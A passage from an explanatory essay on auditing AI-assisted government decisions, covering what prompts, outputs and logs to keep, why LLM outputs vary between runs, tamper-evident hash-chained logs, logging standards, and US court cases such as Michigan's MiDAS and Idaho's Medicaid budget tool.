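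The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Along the way it may call a tool, such as a database of existing permits, and use the result in the rest of its answer. The director reads the answer, edits it and signs the letter. A screenshot of her question and the model's answer would omit most of what determined that answer.

| Item | What to save | What it can help a court decide |
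|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text in force at that moment | Whether a standing instruction favoured refusal |
| User's prompt | The exact wording, with earlier messages | Whether she asked an open question or asked for reasons to refuse |
| Attached and retrieved documents | The passages the model received, and which edition they came from | Whether the model had the page showing bare sand |
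| Model version | The exact release, not the product name | Which model an expert should test |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other limits on word choice, and any seed | Whether a second run could have come out differently |
| Tool calls | Each request and the result that came back | Whether a wrong figure came from the model or the database |
| Raw output | The text before anyone edited it | What the director had in front of her |
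| Human edits | Her drafts, or a comparison with the final letter | What she corrected and what she accepted |
| Times and user | When each step happened and under whose account | Whether she opened the draft before she signed |

The context given to the AI and its raw output are the most important records to save, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them. The file name of a survey may not be enough to recover the passage the AI retrieved from it, since someone may have replaced the survey with a newer edition. Each log entry also needs a reference number shared with the permit application. Without one, the agency may be unable to find the right entry among two million others.

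A reviewer can answer some questions from a trace without rerunning the model. For example, if the letter cites a survey figure that is in neither the context nor the tool results, the raw output shows whether the model or the director added it.

### Scoring models and agents

The list is shorter for a scoring model: the input values, the model file, the threshold and the score. If a benefits agency investigates every claim that scores 80 or more, and one claim scored 87, an expert with these four items can repeat the calculation and will almost always get 87 again. She can then correct a mistaken income figure and see whether the score drops below 80.

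The agency must save the input values the model actually used. If it saves only the claimant's name and looks up her income later, it may find a figure that was corrected after the model ran. It should also keep the program that turned her file into input values, because an error in that program would produce a wrong score even if the model was sound.

Tracing an agent's output requires more records. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends logging the context, output, chosen action, tool call and tool result, along with validation checks, retries, blocked actions and changes to the agent's stored state. The paper notes that a log of only the final answer often hides where two runs diverged.

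In one of their examples, a database query selects records marked "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. In a permit office, that difference could change the agent's count of permits already issued. The refusal letter might read the same either way, so a reviewer would need the saved query to find the mistake.

### Why the same text can produce a different answer

For each token it writes, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, then

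probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*.

Hydari and Iqbal give an example in which four possible next tokens score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The highest-scoring token has a 64 per cent chance of being drawn at temperature 1, 87 per cent at 0.5 and 45 per cent at 2. Each token the software draws becomes part of the context for the next one, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer.

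A formula generates the draws from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. At temperature zero the software skips the draw and always takes the top token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites research showing that a fixed seed and a temperature of zero don't guarantee the same output, though people commonly assume they do.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. They ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace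 and eight with "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab attributed the variation to the way servers group requests. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch because this is faster, and the size of the batch affects the order the chip adds numbers in. The order matters because computers round. With three digits of precision, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the two fours are added first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a model the differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens whose scores are almost equal. The director's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which the agency's own log won't show.

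When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

### Can engineers make replay exact?

Later that month, LMSYS built on this result in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced a similar mode for SGLang, a program that organisations use to run models on their own servers. But the mode can slow down every request on the server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests at once and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the speed of the whole batch fell to about 415 tokens a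 second. They thought this might be why people mostly used repeatable modes for debugging and verification.

The proposed alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks and discards anything that doesn't match. The extra computation is mainly for requests that need repeatable output. That would suit an agency that wants exact replay for benefit refusals but not for meeting notes.

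In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) reduced the slowdown further by fixing the size and layout of the batch containing a protected request. One version of their method took less than 1 per cent longer than ordinary batching and was more than twice as fast as an existing repeatable mode. Their November 2026 paper also complicates the earlier explanation, because on one type of chip a standard routine gave different answers to the same prompt even when the server handled nothing else. In one case a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to change which token the model produced. Engineers therefore have to check each machine as well as control the batches.

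Different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different decision. Qi and colleagues found that with ordinary batching, only 52.59 per cent of comparisons produced identical text. But in a separate test of 188 requests where the model had to choose and fill in a software command, changing the batch altered the command in only two, or about 1 per cent. The sample is small, but at that rate an agency with 10,000 cases would have roughly a hundred in which other people's requests could change the command. These would probably be close cases, where the model gave the leading options nearly equal probability.

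*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem", which is right for an organisation that runs its own copy of a model and keeps the machine and software unchanged. Qi and colleagues guarantee identical results only for fixed hardware, software versions and settings, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can significantly change a model's responses. An agency that buys access to a supplier's model controls none of these conditions. Some suppliers let customers set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that suppliers may promise only their best effort to repeat an output, because the equipment behind the service can change.

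### Changed files and retired models

Replay can also fail because the agency's files have changed. If the agency has added a new coral survey, the director's original question may retrieve different pages, which changes the model's context. Saving the retrieved passages solves this, because an expert can give them to the model without repeating the search. If the system is an agent, the expert can also supply the recorded tool results instead of querying a live database.

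An agency needs the original model to run an output again, whatever else it has saved. Suppliers replace old versions and eventually stop offering them. An agency that uses an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, can keep a copy and run it years later. An agency that rents access has only a version name once the supplier retires the model, and running the saved prompt on the successor shows only how the successor responds.

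*Beyond Reproducibility* describes comparing outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model without announcing it. An agency could do something similar by saving the answers to a fixed set of test prompts, then rerunning the prompts every week and comparing the results. It would have to run each prompt several times, because the way requests are batched can change an answer even when the model is the same.

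The date of a model update may also matter legally. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that some updates should count as amendments to the rule the system applies, and so require a new procedure. A court could enforce that requirement only if the agency had recorded which version it used and when.

For a rented model, the contract determines how much of this is possible. Before using the tool in decisions, an agency should find out

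- whether the supplier reports the exact model version with each answer,
- how much notice it gives before retiring a version, and whether the agency can still run that version for cases under appeal,
- how long it keeps prompts and outputs, and whether the agency can export them first, and
- whether it will suspend deletion when someone sues.

Advance notice that a model will be retired is useful even if the supplier won't extend access, because the agency can spend the remaining weeks testing the model on disputed cases. The supplier's logs are a poor substitute for the agency's own because they don't record what an official did with an answer after copying it into a letter.

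### What a partial replay can prove

Suppose an agency saved the prompt, the context and the model version for a refused grant, but not the seed. An expert runs the request 100 times and gets "yes, this grant falls under the ban" 82 times and "no" 18 times. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate of "yes" is about 73 to 88 per cent.

That interval measures how stable the output is, not whether it is right. A model could answer "yes" 100 times out of 100 and be wrong every time. Someone has to read the grant application and apply the legal standard to find out whether the answer is right. The agency also has to test the tool on many cases to find out how often it is right.

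Variation in the model's answers can still matter to a court. The applicant could argue that the same request would have produced the opposite answer about one time in five, and ask what the official did to check the answer she received. The 18 contrary answers matter little if she read the application and reached her own conclusion, but if she copied the model's answer, the outcome depended partly on chance.

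The expert can learn more by changing one thing at a time. She might remove the words "at all" from a question like the one Justin Fox asked about NEH grants, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" If "yes" answers then fell from 82 in 100 runs to 31, the new interval would be about 23 to 41 per cent. The two intervals are so far apart that chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the expert could say that the wording strongly affected the answer. She could use the same method to test whether an applicant's nationality made a difference.

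These results describe the system as the expert ran it. If she used the original version with the saved context and settings, the results are good evidence about the original decision, although the server's load will have been different. If she had to guess the temperature, the 82 per cent could be far off, because a higher temperature makes the answers vary more. In that case, she should repeat the test at several plausible temperatures and report all the results. If she used a newer model, she can show that the prompt is ambiguous enough to cause errors in that model, but not that it caused errors in the old one.

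### How can a court tell whether someone altered the log?

The agency that keeps the log may later be the defendant, so a challenger may suspect that someone has altered it. Agencies can make later changes visible with hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from data. The widely used SHA-256 method turns text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. A chained log works as follows.

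1. The program computes the hash of the first entry and stores it.
2. When the second entry arrives, the program joins the first hash to the new text and computes the hash of both together.
3. It repeats this for every later entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. At the end of each day, the agency sends the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as a court registry or an independent auditor.

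Suppose the log shows that the director signed a refusal at 4:02 but didn't open the draft until 4:10. After the boat owner sues, an official changes 4:10 to 3:50. An expert who recomputes the hashes will find that the altered entry no longer matches its stored hash. The official could recompute that hash and every later one in seconds, but the final hash would then differ from the copy held outside the agency. Without that copy, anyone who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain undetected.

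The same check detects entries that were deleted or inserted in the part of the chain covered by the last outside copy. It can't detect that an entry was never made. If the director consulted a chatbot on her own phone, the agency's chain will be valid without the conversation. The check also can't show that an entry is true. If the clerk logs in as the director and clicks "Reviewed", the false entry will still pass.

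An independent count can help find missing entries. If the supplier billed the agency for 5,200 requests in March and the log contains 4,900, the agency needs to explain the other 300. To identify false entries, a court still has to rely on testimony and evidence such as door records or the director's calendar.

### Storage is cheap, but privacy and security are not

Storing text costs almost nothing. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions and saves 20,000 tokens for each, at about 4 bytes a token, it needs 0.8 gigabytes. If an agent calls the model forty times per decision and the agency saves 20,000 tokens for each call, the total is 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Scans and images take more space, but the log can point to one fixed copy of each.

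Building and running the logging system costs more than the storage. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) count creating and storing decision logs among the costs of explainable AI, and argue that an explanation is worth providing only if its benefits exceed its costs. A few gigabytes and some engineering time are easy to justify for a tool that refuses disability benefits, but less so for one that corrects spelling.

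Privacy is the harder problem, because the context for a disability claim may contain the claimant's whole medical file. Logging it creates a second copy, often in a system that engineers run under looser access rules than those for the case files. An attacker who breaks into the log could get thousands of medical files at once, and perhaps passwords that someone pasted into a prompt. A detailed log is also a form of staff monitoring, since it shows how long each official looked at each draft.

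Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, warn that indiscriminate recording raises concerns about privacy and surveillance, and that too much information can obscure a process. A judge who receives forty million log entries may learn less than one who receives the nine items in the table above for the case before her. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that partial records can make a problem appear to lie in the wrong place. If an agency logs the model carefully but keeps few records of what its staff did, a bad decision will tend to look like the model's fault.

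Agencies can reduce these risks by storing each sensitive document once, under the same access rules as the case file, and putting only its hash in the log. An expert can later use the hash, which doesn't contain the document, to confirm that the stored copy is the one the model received. The agency can then delete the document when the law requires without altering the log. Someone who sees the hash of a short text may be able to guess the text, for example by computing the hashes of "Yes" and "No" and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the agency keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the text.

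Deleting everything quickly is the simplest way to protect people's privacy, but it also harms them, because a claimant whose benefits stopped has more reason than anyone to want the file that the model received. The Department of Transportation's seven-day deletion policy depends on a busy employee recognising within a week what a court may want years later. A safer design would automatically save whatever contributed to a decision and delete the rest. Records law sets the minimum retention periods, which differ between countries.

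### The logging standards

Standards bodies are still working out what an AI log should contain. The main international project is ISO/IEC 24970. Countries voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that it had just reached the final-draft stage. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, refers to a 2026 edition (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN, the European standards committee, plans to publish the European version in June 2027.

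In the earlier draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a typical log entry contains a time, a source, an event type, the data and a severity level. The draft covers human actions as well as the model's, including when a user overrides an output. It requires developers to explain in their technical documentation how they chose which events to log, how accurate the timestamps are and what happens if the log runs out of space. A court could use these explanations to judge whether a missing entry means that nothing happened or that the system wasn't recording.

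The draft makes risk the main test of what to log. It requires log entries to be linkable only where linking them is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A supplier that considers a summarising tool low-risk might therefore log too little for a court to review a decision based on one of its summaries.

A companion draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), covers logging under the European Union's AI Act. CEN opened it for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027. The draft would require suppliers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. This suits court cases better than a fixed number of days, because people often discover late that a decision was wrong.

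But the companion draft defines traceability for a different purpose, and its logs must let a regulator or the supplier verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The permit tool could pass that test on the day the clerk produced sixty refusals, because it did what its designers intended. To show that the director never read the refusals, the agency would need its own record of who opened, edited and signed each letter.

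## What must be on file about the AI system as a whole?

A complete log can show that a claimant scored 87 for suspected fraud, that the cut-off was 80 and that an investigator opened her case the next morning. These entries can all be accurate even if the tool flags thousands of honest people, because no single file contains the tool's error rate. To find that rate, someone has to check many decisions against the right answers and keep the results.

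### How a faulty system produces regular files

Suppose an unemployment agency scores 10,000 claims for fraud, and investigators later establish the truth about every one of them.

| Claimants | Honest claims | Honest claims flagged | Fraudulent claims | Fraudulent claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 7,900 | 79 | 100 | 80 |
| Several employers | 1,950 | 390 | 50 | 40 |
| All | 9,850 | 469 | 150 | 120 |

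The tool was right about 9,501 of the 10,000 claims, so the agency could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. But 469 of the 589 claims it flagged, or 80 per cent, were honest. It flagged 20 per cent of honest claimants with several employers but only 1 per cent of those with one. Its developers may have trained it on old investigations that had focused on people with several jobs.

The cut-off may be wrong too. If a cut-off of 90 would flag only 100 honest claims and still catch 100 of the 150 frauds, the agency had a poor reason for choosing 80. A claimant with a score of 87 can't see this in her own file. If she appeals and wins, the agency corrects the mistake in her case but not the other 468.

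The agency therefore needs a validation record: the counts in the table, the model version tested, how the testers chose the cases, who decided the right answers, and why the agency chose that cut-off. The size of the test also matters. If a tool makes no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If only 30 of those cases involved people with several employers, the error rate for that group could be as high as about 10 per cent.

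The tool's error rate also needs to be compared with that of officials, who make mistakes too. Ho, Martin and colleagues note in *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025) that nearly half of food-assistance denials in 2023 were improper or lacked adequate notice. A tool that was wrong in a quarter of its denials might be an improvement, but an agency can't know this if it has measured neither its staff's error rate nor the tool's.

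### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided unemployment fraud cases without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. It followed decision trees that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had written, and a federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked. When a claim didn't match the wages an employer had reported, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers produced the same finding even if she wrote that she hadn't meant to mislead anyone, because the program could not judge intent. Patti Jo Cahoo, who never answered her questionnaire,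 owed $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

Some of the discrepancies were not real. According to Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS found fraud whenever someone reported no income for a week but had earned some in the same quarter. That would include a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake by averaging people's incomes.

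The agency withheld the facts behind its suspicions. Its consultants had advised it to tell claimants how much money was at stake, warn them that failing to respond would count against them, and have an examiner review each recommended decision. The new questionnaire left out the amount and the warning, and the agency let MiDAS issue findings without a review. But the consultants had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

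Reports of the error rate often mix figures for different sets of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that the state had reviewed only some of them and found 93 per cent of those wrong. The trade publication Government Technology reported that the fully automated process falsely accused about 20,000 people. It also reported that the agency was reviewing another 28,000 findings in which staff had some part, and that these had a lower but still significant error rate. The figure of roughly 40,000 in Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, would have to include many people from the second group. Human involvement offered limited protection because staff applied the same decision trees.

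Logs of individual cases were still useful. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. But the system labeled every automatic step "batch," and the steps in her case had that label. They took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency had warnings about the system as a whole. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees and nobody had listened, according to a 2021 opinion in the same case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The director turned off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor wrote that an automated system may not make fraud determinations.

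The litigation produced settlements but little precedent. In one, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automatic findings. Carr reports that it later agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, in a settlement approved in January 2024. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that two supervisors were immune from suit because no earlier case had clearly established that the procedures at issue were unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes someone's property.

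### Idaho's untested budget tool

Idaho's Medicaid programme sets a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who lives outside an institution. Around 2011 a new formula cut some budgets by as much as 42 per cent. The state had built the formula itself but refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a press report republished by the University of Michigan.

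In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho gives the example of a participant whose calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a total. Anyone could check the sums in her file, but it didn't show where the dollar amounts had come from.

The lawsuit revealed that the state had started with 3,512 records and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the remaining records, one showed a budget of $24 million and many had identity numbers that matched nobody. The state's statistical software could use only 733. The state argued that 733 was a large enough sample, which might be true if the missing records resembled the others. But they did not entirely resemble them, because one region had changed its record-keeping and was badly under-represented.

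The state's own officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little. When staff used to reconsider budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed. That probably overstates the tool's general error rate, since people with inadequate budgets had more reason to ask for a review. But the state could offer no better figure, because it had never checked how many people the tool gave too little. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics" when the state pointed out that the average participant spent less than his budget.

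A manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice while the lawsuit was pending. The advice is understandable, because a test that found errors would have helped the plaintiffs, but it left the state using a tool it had reason to doubt.

Individual appeals couldn't make up for the lack of testing. Hearing officers had no power to change a budget, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said they thought questioning the formula's result was beyond their authority and expertise. Winmill held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and violated due process. He said he was "not requiring perfection", but he ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests with the plaintiffs' lawyers.

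The settlement that followed required the state to develop a new model with an outside expert and disclose the standards it used (National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*). The plaintiffs' lawyers at the ACLU of Idaho say on their *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state has yet to introduce a fair system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

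### Houston's secret teacher scores

Idaho kept its formula from the public, but Houston's school district didn't have the formula for its teacher scores. From 2011 to 2015, the district used SAS's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, compared with the state average. SAS kept the code and methods secret from both the district and the teachers.

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) recounts that the district never checked the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. Neither could the teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Yet a difference of 0.02 points could move a teacher from "below" to "well below", and the district aimed to remove 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

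The district explained in its guidance that it would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's information because doing so meant paying to rerun the whole analysis. The new run could also change everyone else's score. A teacher who wanted to verify her score therefore needed the data behind all the others.

Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to throw out the teachers' claim that the secrecy denied them a fair procedure. He compared them to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have their urine samples retested because the laboratory had destroyed them. An appeals court overturned those dismissals. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but wrote that the remedy would be to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

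He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too inaccurate to be rational. Governments may use "blunt tools", he wrote, and even one of the teachers' experts agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. So the teachers prevailed at that stage because they couldn't check the calculation. Winmill went further in Idaho and held that unreliability could itself violate due process, but he had evidence that the state had built its tool from bad data and never tested it.

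### When does a vendor's secrecy give way?

Companies have real reasons to protect their products. In Idaho, assessors scored participants using a booklet owned by the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. The state let participants look at particular questions and answers but not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher said copying would cost it sales and let people rehearse their answers.

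Winmill weighed that against the risk of error. Assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He thought a protective order, which limits who may see material and what they may do with it, could remove most of the danger to the publisher. Participants also needed only the scoring pages and worksheets, not the whole booklet.

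The state later considered a replacement whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from reading the manual. A magistrate judge rejected that ban in 2023, writing that it "defies logic" to keep the manual from people even during their appeals (ACLU of Idaho, 2023).

A protective order mainly helps people who have lawyers and experts. Someone appealing alone over a $3,000 cut will not hire a statistician to read source code. A published table of the tool's errors would help her more, and it discloses no code. An expert with access should be able to run the tool with changed inputs as well as read its code, since the Houston expert had access to code but couldn't reproduce a score.

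### The law on technical models

Arkansas lost a case over a home-care algorithm because it had not properly told the public about the method. In January 2016 its human services department began using a formula to set the hours of home care that people with disabilities received. Nurses had previously set the hours. Seven recipients sued. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they alleged that the change cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. In that 2017 decision, the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting them.

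In one well-known error, the tool reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems", according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*. Recipients also complained that the state could not produce figures on how many people had gained or lost hours. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who helped design the system, said that research supported it and that people didn't need to understand it: "My washing machine isn't simple." But recipients had no way to judge the formula comparable to seeing whether a washing machine gets clothes clean. Fries also thought Arkansas had introduced the system badly and ignored his advice.

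In May 2018 a state court held that the public notice of the rule had failed to describe the nature and significance of the new method. The court barred the department from using the method until it adopted the rule properly (Arkansas Department of Human Services). The ruling did not depend on the formula's accuracy. The department then issued an emergency rule, and the trial court held the department in contempt. The state supreme court reversed the contempt finding in 2019 because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of the order (Justia's 2019 summary). An agency that loses because its notice was defective can try again with the same method and a better notice.

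Federal courts have imposed similar duties on agencies since *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set pollution limits for new cement plants based partly on tests, but it released the details of those tests only after adopting the limits. The D.C. Circuit sent the rule back because the public can't usefully comment on data "known only to the agency".

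In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the same court examined a computer model the EPA had used to forecast how different pollution limits would affect power companies. It upheld the rule, but said that an agency using such a model should disclose its assumptions and data, consider comments on them and admit uncertainty. The court also wrote, in an often-quoted line, that the agency, not the computer, remains responsible for the policy.

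Later decisions show how the D.C. Circuit enforces these duties. In 1994 it rejected the EPA's use of a general air-pollution model for a chemical that didn't behave as the model assumed. In 2007 it struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the public had no chance to comment on the method behind a crash-risk model. A year later it told the Federal Communications Commission to release the blacked-out parts of studies it had relied on. Ascher and Lewis summarise the law as placing an "affirmative burden" on agencies to explain a model's assumptions and method, and to give a full analytical defence of anything that commenters challenge.

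The disclosure duty from *Portland Cement* has two weaknesses. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote as an appeals judge in the 2008 case that the duty had little basis in the text of the APA. The duty also grew out of rulemaking, where the public can comment before the agency acts. Someone who loses her benefits because of a score has no comment period, so she has to rely on due process or the agency's general duty to explain itself.

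### Does that law reach a language model?

An economist can list the assumptions in a model of the power industry, such as the price of coal, and a critic can change one and rerun the model, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose language model. The agency usually hasn't seen the training data either, because it buys the model from a company that keeps the data secret.

*FAR from the APA*, an essay on the regulatory-law blog Notice & Comment, treats missing information about a model's training as a serious legal defect. Language models learn partly from internet forums, which contain racist and sexist remarks. If those remarks influence an answer, an agency that adopts it may unknowingly rely on a factor that Congress excluded. The essay concludes that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires, at minimum, information about how the developer trained the model.

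Courts have long accepted that an agency can't inspect its officials' minds either, but *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* argues that courts had no choice with people, whereas agencies can choose not to use AI. Officials also take an oath, and whistleblower laws protect them if they speak up.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect the APA to have much less effect. If the final rule fits the evidence, and the agency answers the important comments and explains the rule coherently, they think a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless something else looks suspicious. They still see more risk in a public chatbot than in a model trained on data the agency controls. They also think an agency can defend its decision more easily if it asks a model for three possible standards and chooses among them than if it adopts the only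 one the model proposed.

Their prediction seems right for a model that helped draft text which officials then checked. It is less convincing when the agency relies on the model's output as evidence, such as a finding that 8,000 comments oppose a rule or that a regulation's costs exceed its benefits. The output then serves the same purpose as the crash-risk model, and the agency should have to defend it in the same way.

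A description of the training data would not be enough for that defence. Knowing that a model learned from a particular forum doesn't show whether it treats permit applicants differently by nationality. The agency could find out by running 1,000 applications through the model twice, changing only the nationality. For a language model, the duty to explain assumptions and method could therefore require the agency to disclose the prompt, the version, the test cases, the error counts and the known limits.

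But training data does matter for deciding whether to trust the test. If an agency tests a model on comments from an old rulemaking, the model may have learned the agency's published response to those comments during training. It would then do better on the test than on new comments. Unless the developer can rule this out, the agency should include cases that were never public or that date from after the model's training, though even a good test covers only the problems its designers thought of.

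### Getting the documents before buying the tool

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that over half of the agencies it studied mainly buy generative AI instead of building it. Most federal AI purchases go through Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial products and favours the terms that ordinary customers get. *FAR from the APA* argues that agencies therefore can't compel sellers to disclose training information or audit logs. It recommends the slower process in Part 15, which lets agencies negotiate their own terms.

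The essay overstates the conflict when it says that agencies generally can't buy a model under Part 12 and also comply with the APA in rulemaking. It acknowledges that an agency may ask for extra rights and the seller may agree. The agency can also write its own tests and record the results without seeing the training data. Slower purchasing makes sense for a tool that will help decide benefit claims, but hardly for one that transcribes meetings.

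Besides the promises about versions and logs that make later replay possible, the contract should secure

- the seller's own test results, including known weaknesses and differences between groups,
- permission for the agency to test the tool and publish what it finds, and
- the right to give documents and working access to courts and opposing experts under a protective order.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026 that would bind contractors directly. Its subjects include control of data, moving data between suppliers, and "woke AI". Technology companies objected that the clause was vague and threatened their intellectual property.

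### What federal policy requires for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main federal rules in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. A tool that determines who receives benefits would normally qualify, but one that summarises evidence for an official might not, if the agency maintains that her own reading of the evidence was the principal basis for the decision.

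For high-impact uses, agencies had a year to put these practices in place:

- testing before deployment, under conditions like those of real use,
- a written impact assessment covering the purpose, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and an independent review,
- continuing monitoring for poor performance and harm,
- trained staff with the power to intervene, and
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

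The memorandum requires an agency that can't see the model's code or data to test the model by submitting queries and examining the answers, or by having the vendor run the agency's test cases. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the tool unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The monitoring requirement would have addressed Idaho's failure to check its tool. The appeal requirement alone would have changed little, because Idaho already had appeals.

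A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It replaced a Biden-era policy that had required transparency documents for some uses, and it gives more weight to privacy, government data and American-made products. In December 2025, M-26-04 added requirements for language models. It is mainly about political neutrality, but it also requires agencies to ask sellers for basic documentation, such as a model card describing the model and its limits.

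A private person generally can't sue to enforce any of these memoranda, which are instructions to agencies. For example, a claimant couldn't get a court to order an impact assessment just because M-25-21 calls for one. The memoranda bind a contractor only if the agency writes their requirements into the contract.

She can use the memoranda indirectly. She may learn that a tool exists from the inventories of AI uses that agencies must publish, and she can request the impact assessment under FOIA. If the agency skipped a test that OMB required, she can cite the omission as evidence that it acted arbitrarily. Ho and colleagues go further, arguing that adopting AI without evaluating it is probably arbitrary in itself and probably violates due process. Under the due-process test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the risk that a procedure will wrongly take someone's benefits, and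 an agency that has never measured its tool's errors can't say how large that risk is.

Winmill's ruling in Idaho supports that argument, but it concerned a tool with documented faults, and it does not bind other judges. A claimant whose agency has kept no test results would first have to show that the tool was unreliable. The Idaho plaintiffs did that after years of litigation, using the state's own data and its analyst's testimony.

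## How long must US agencies keep prompts, outputs and logs?

The Federal Records Act governs what US agencies must document, how long they must keep it and when they may destroy it. It sets no single retention period for AI material, so an agency may have to keep one prompt for years and be free to delete another the same day. An agency that can't produce a prompt in court may therefore have deleted it lawfully.

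### The duty to document decisions

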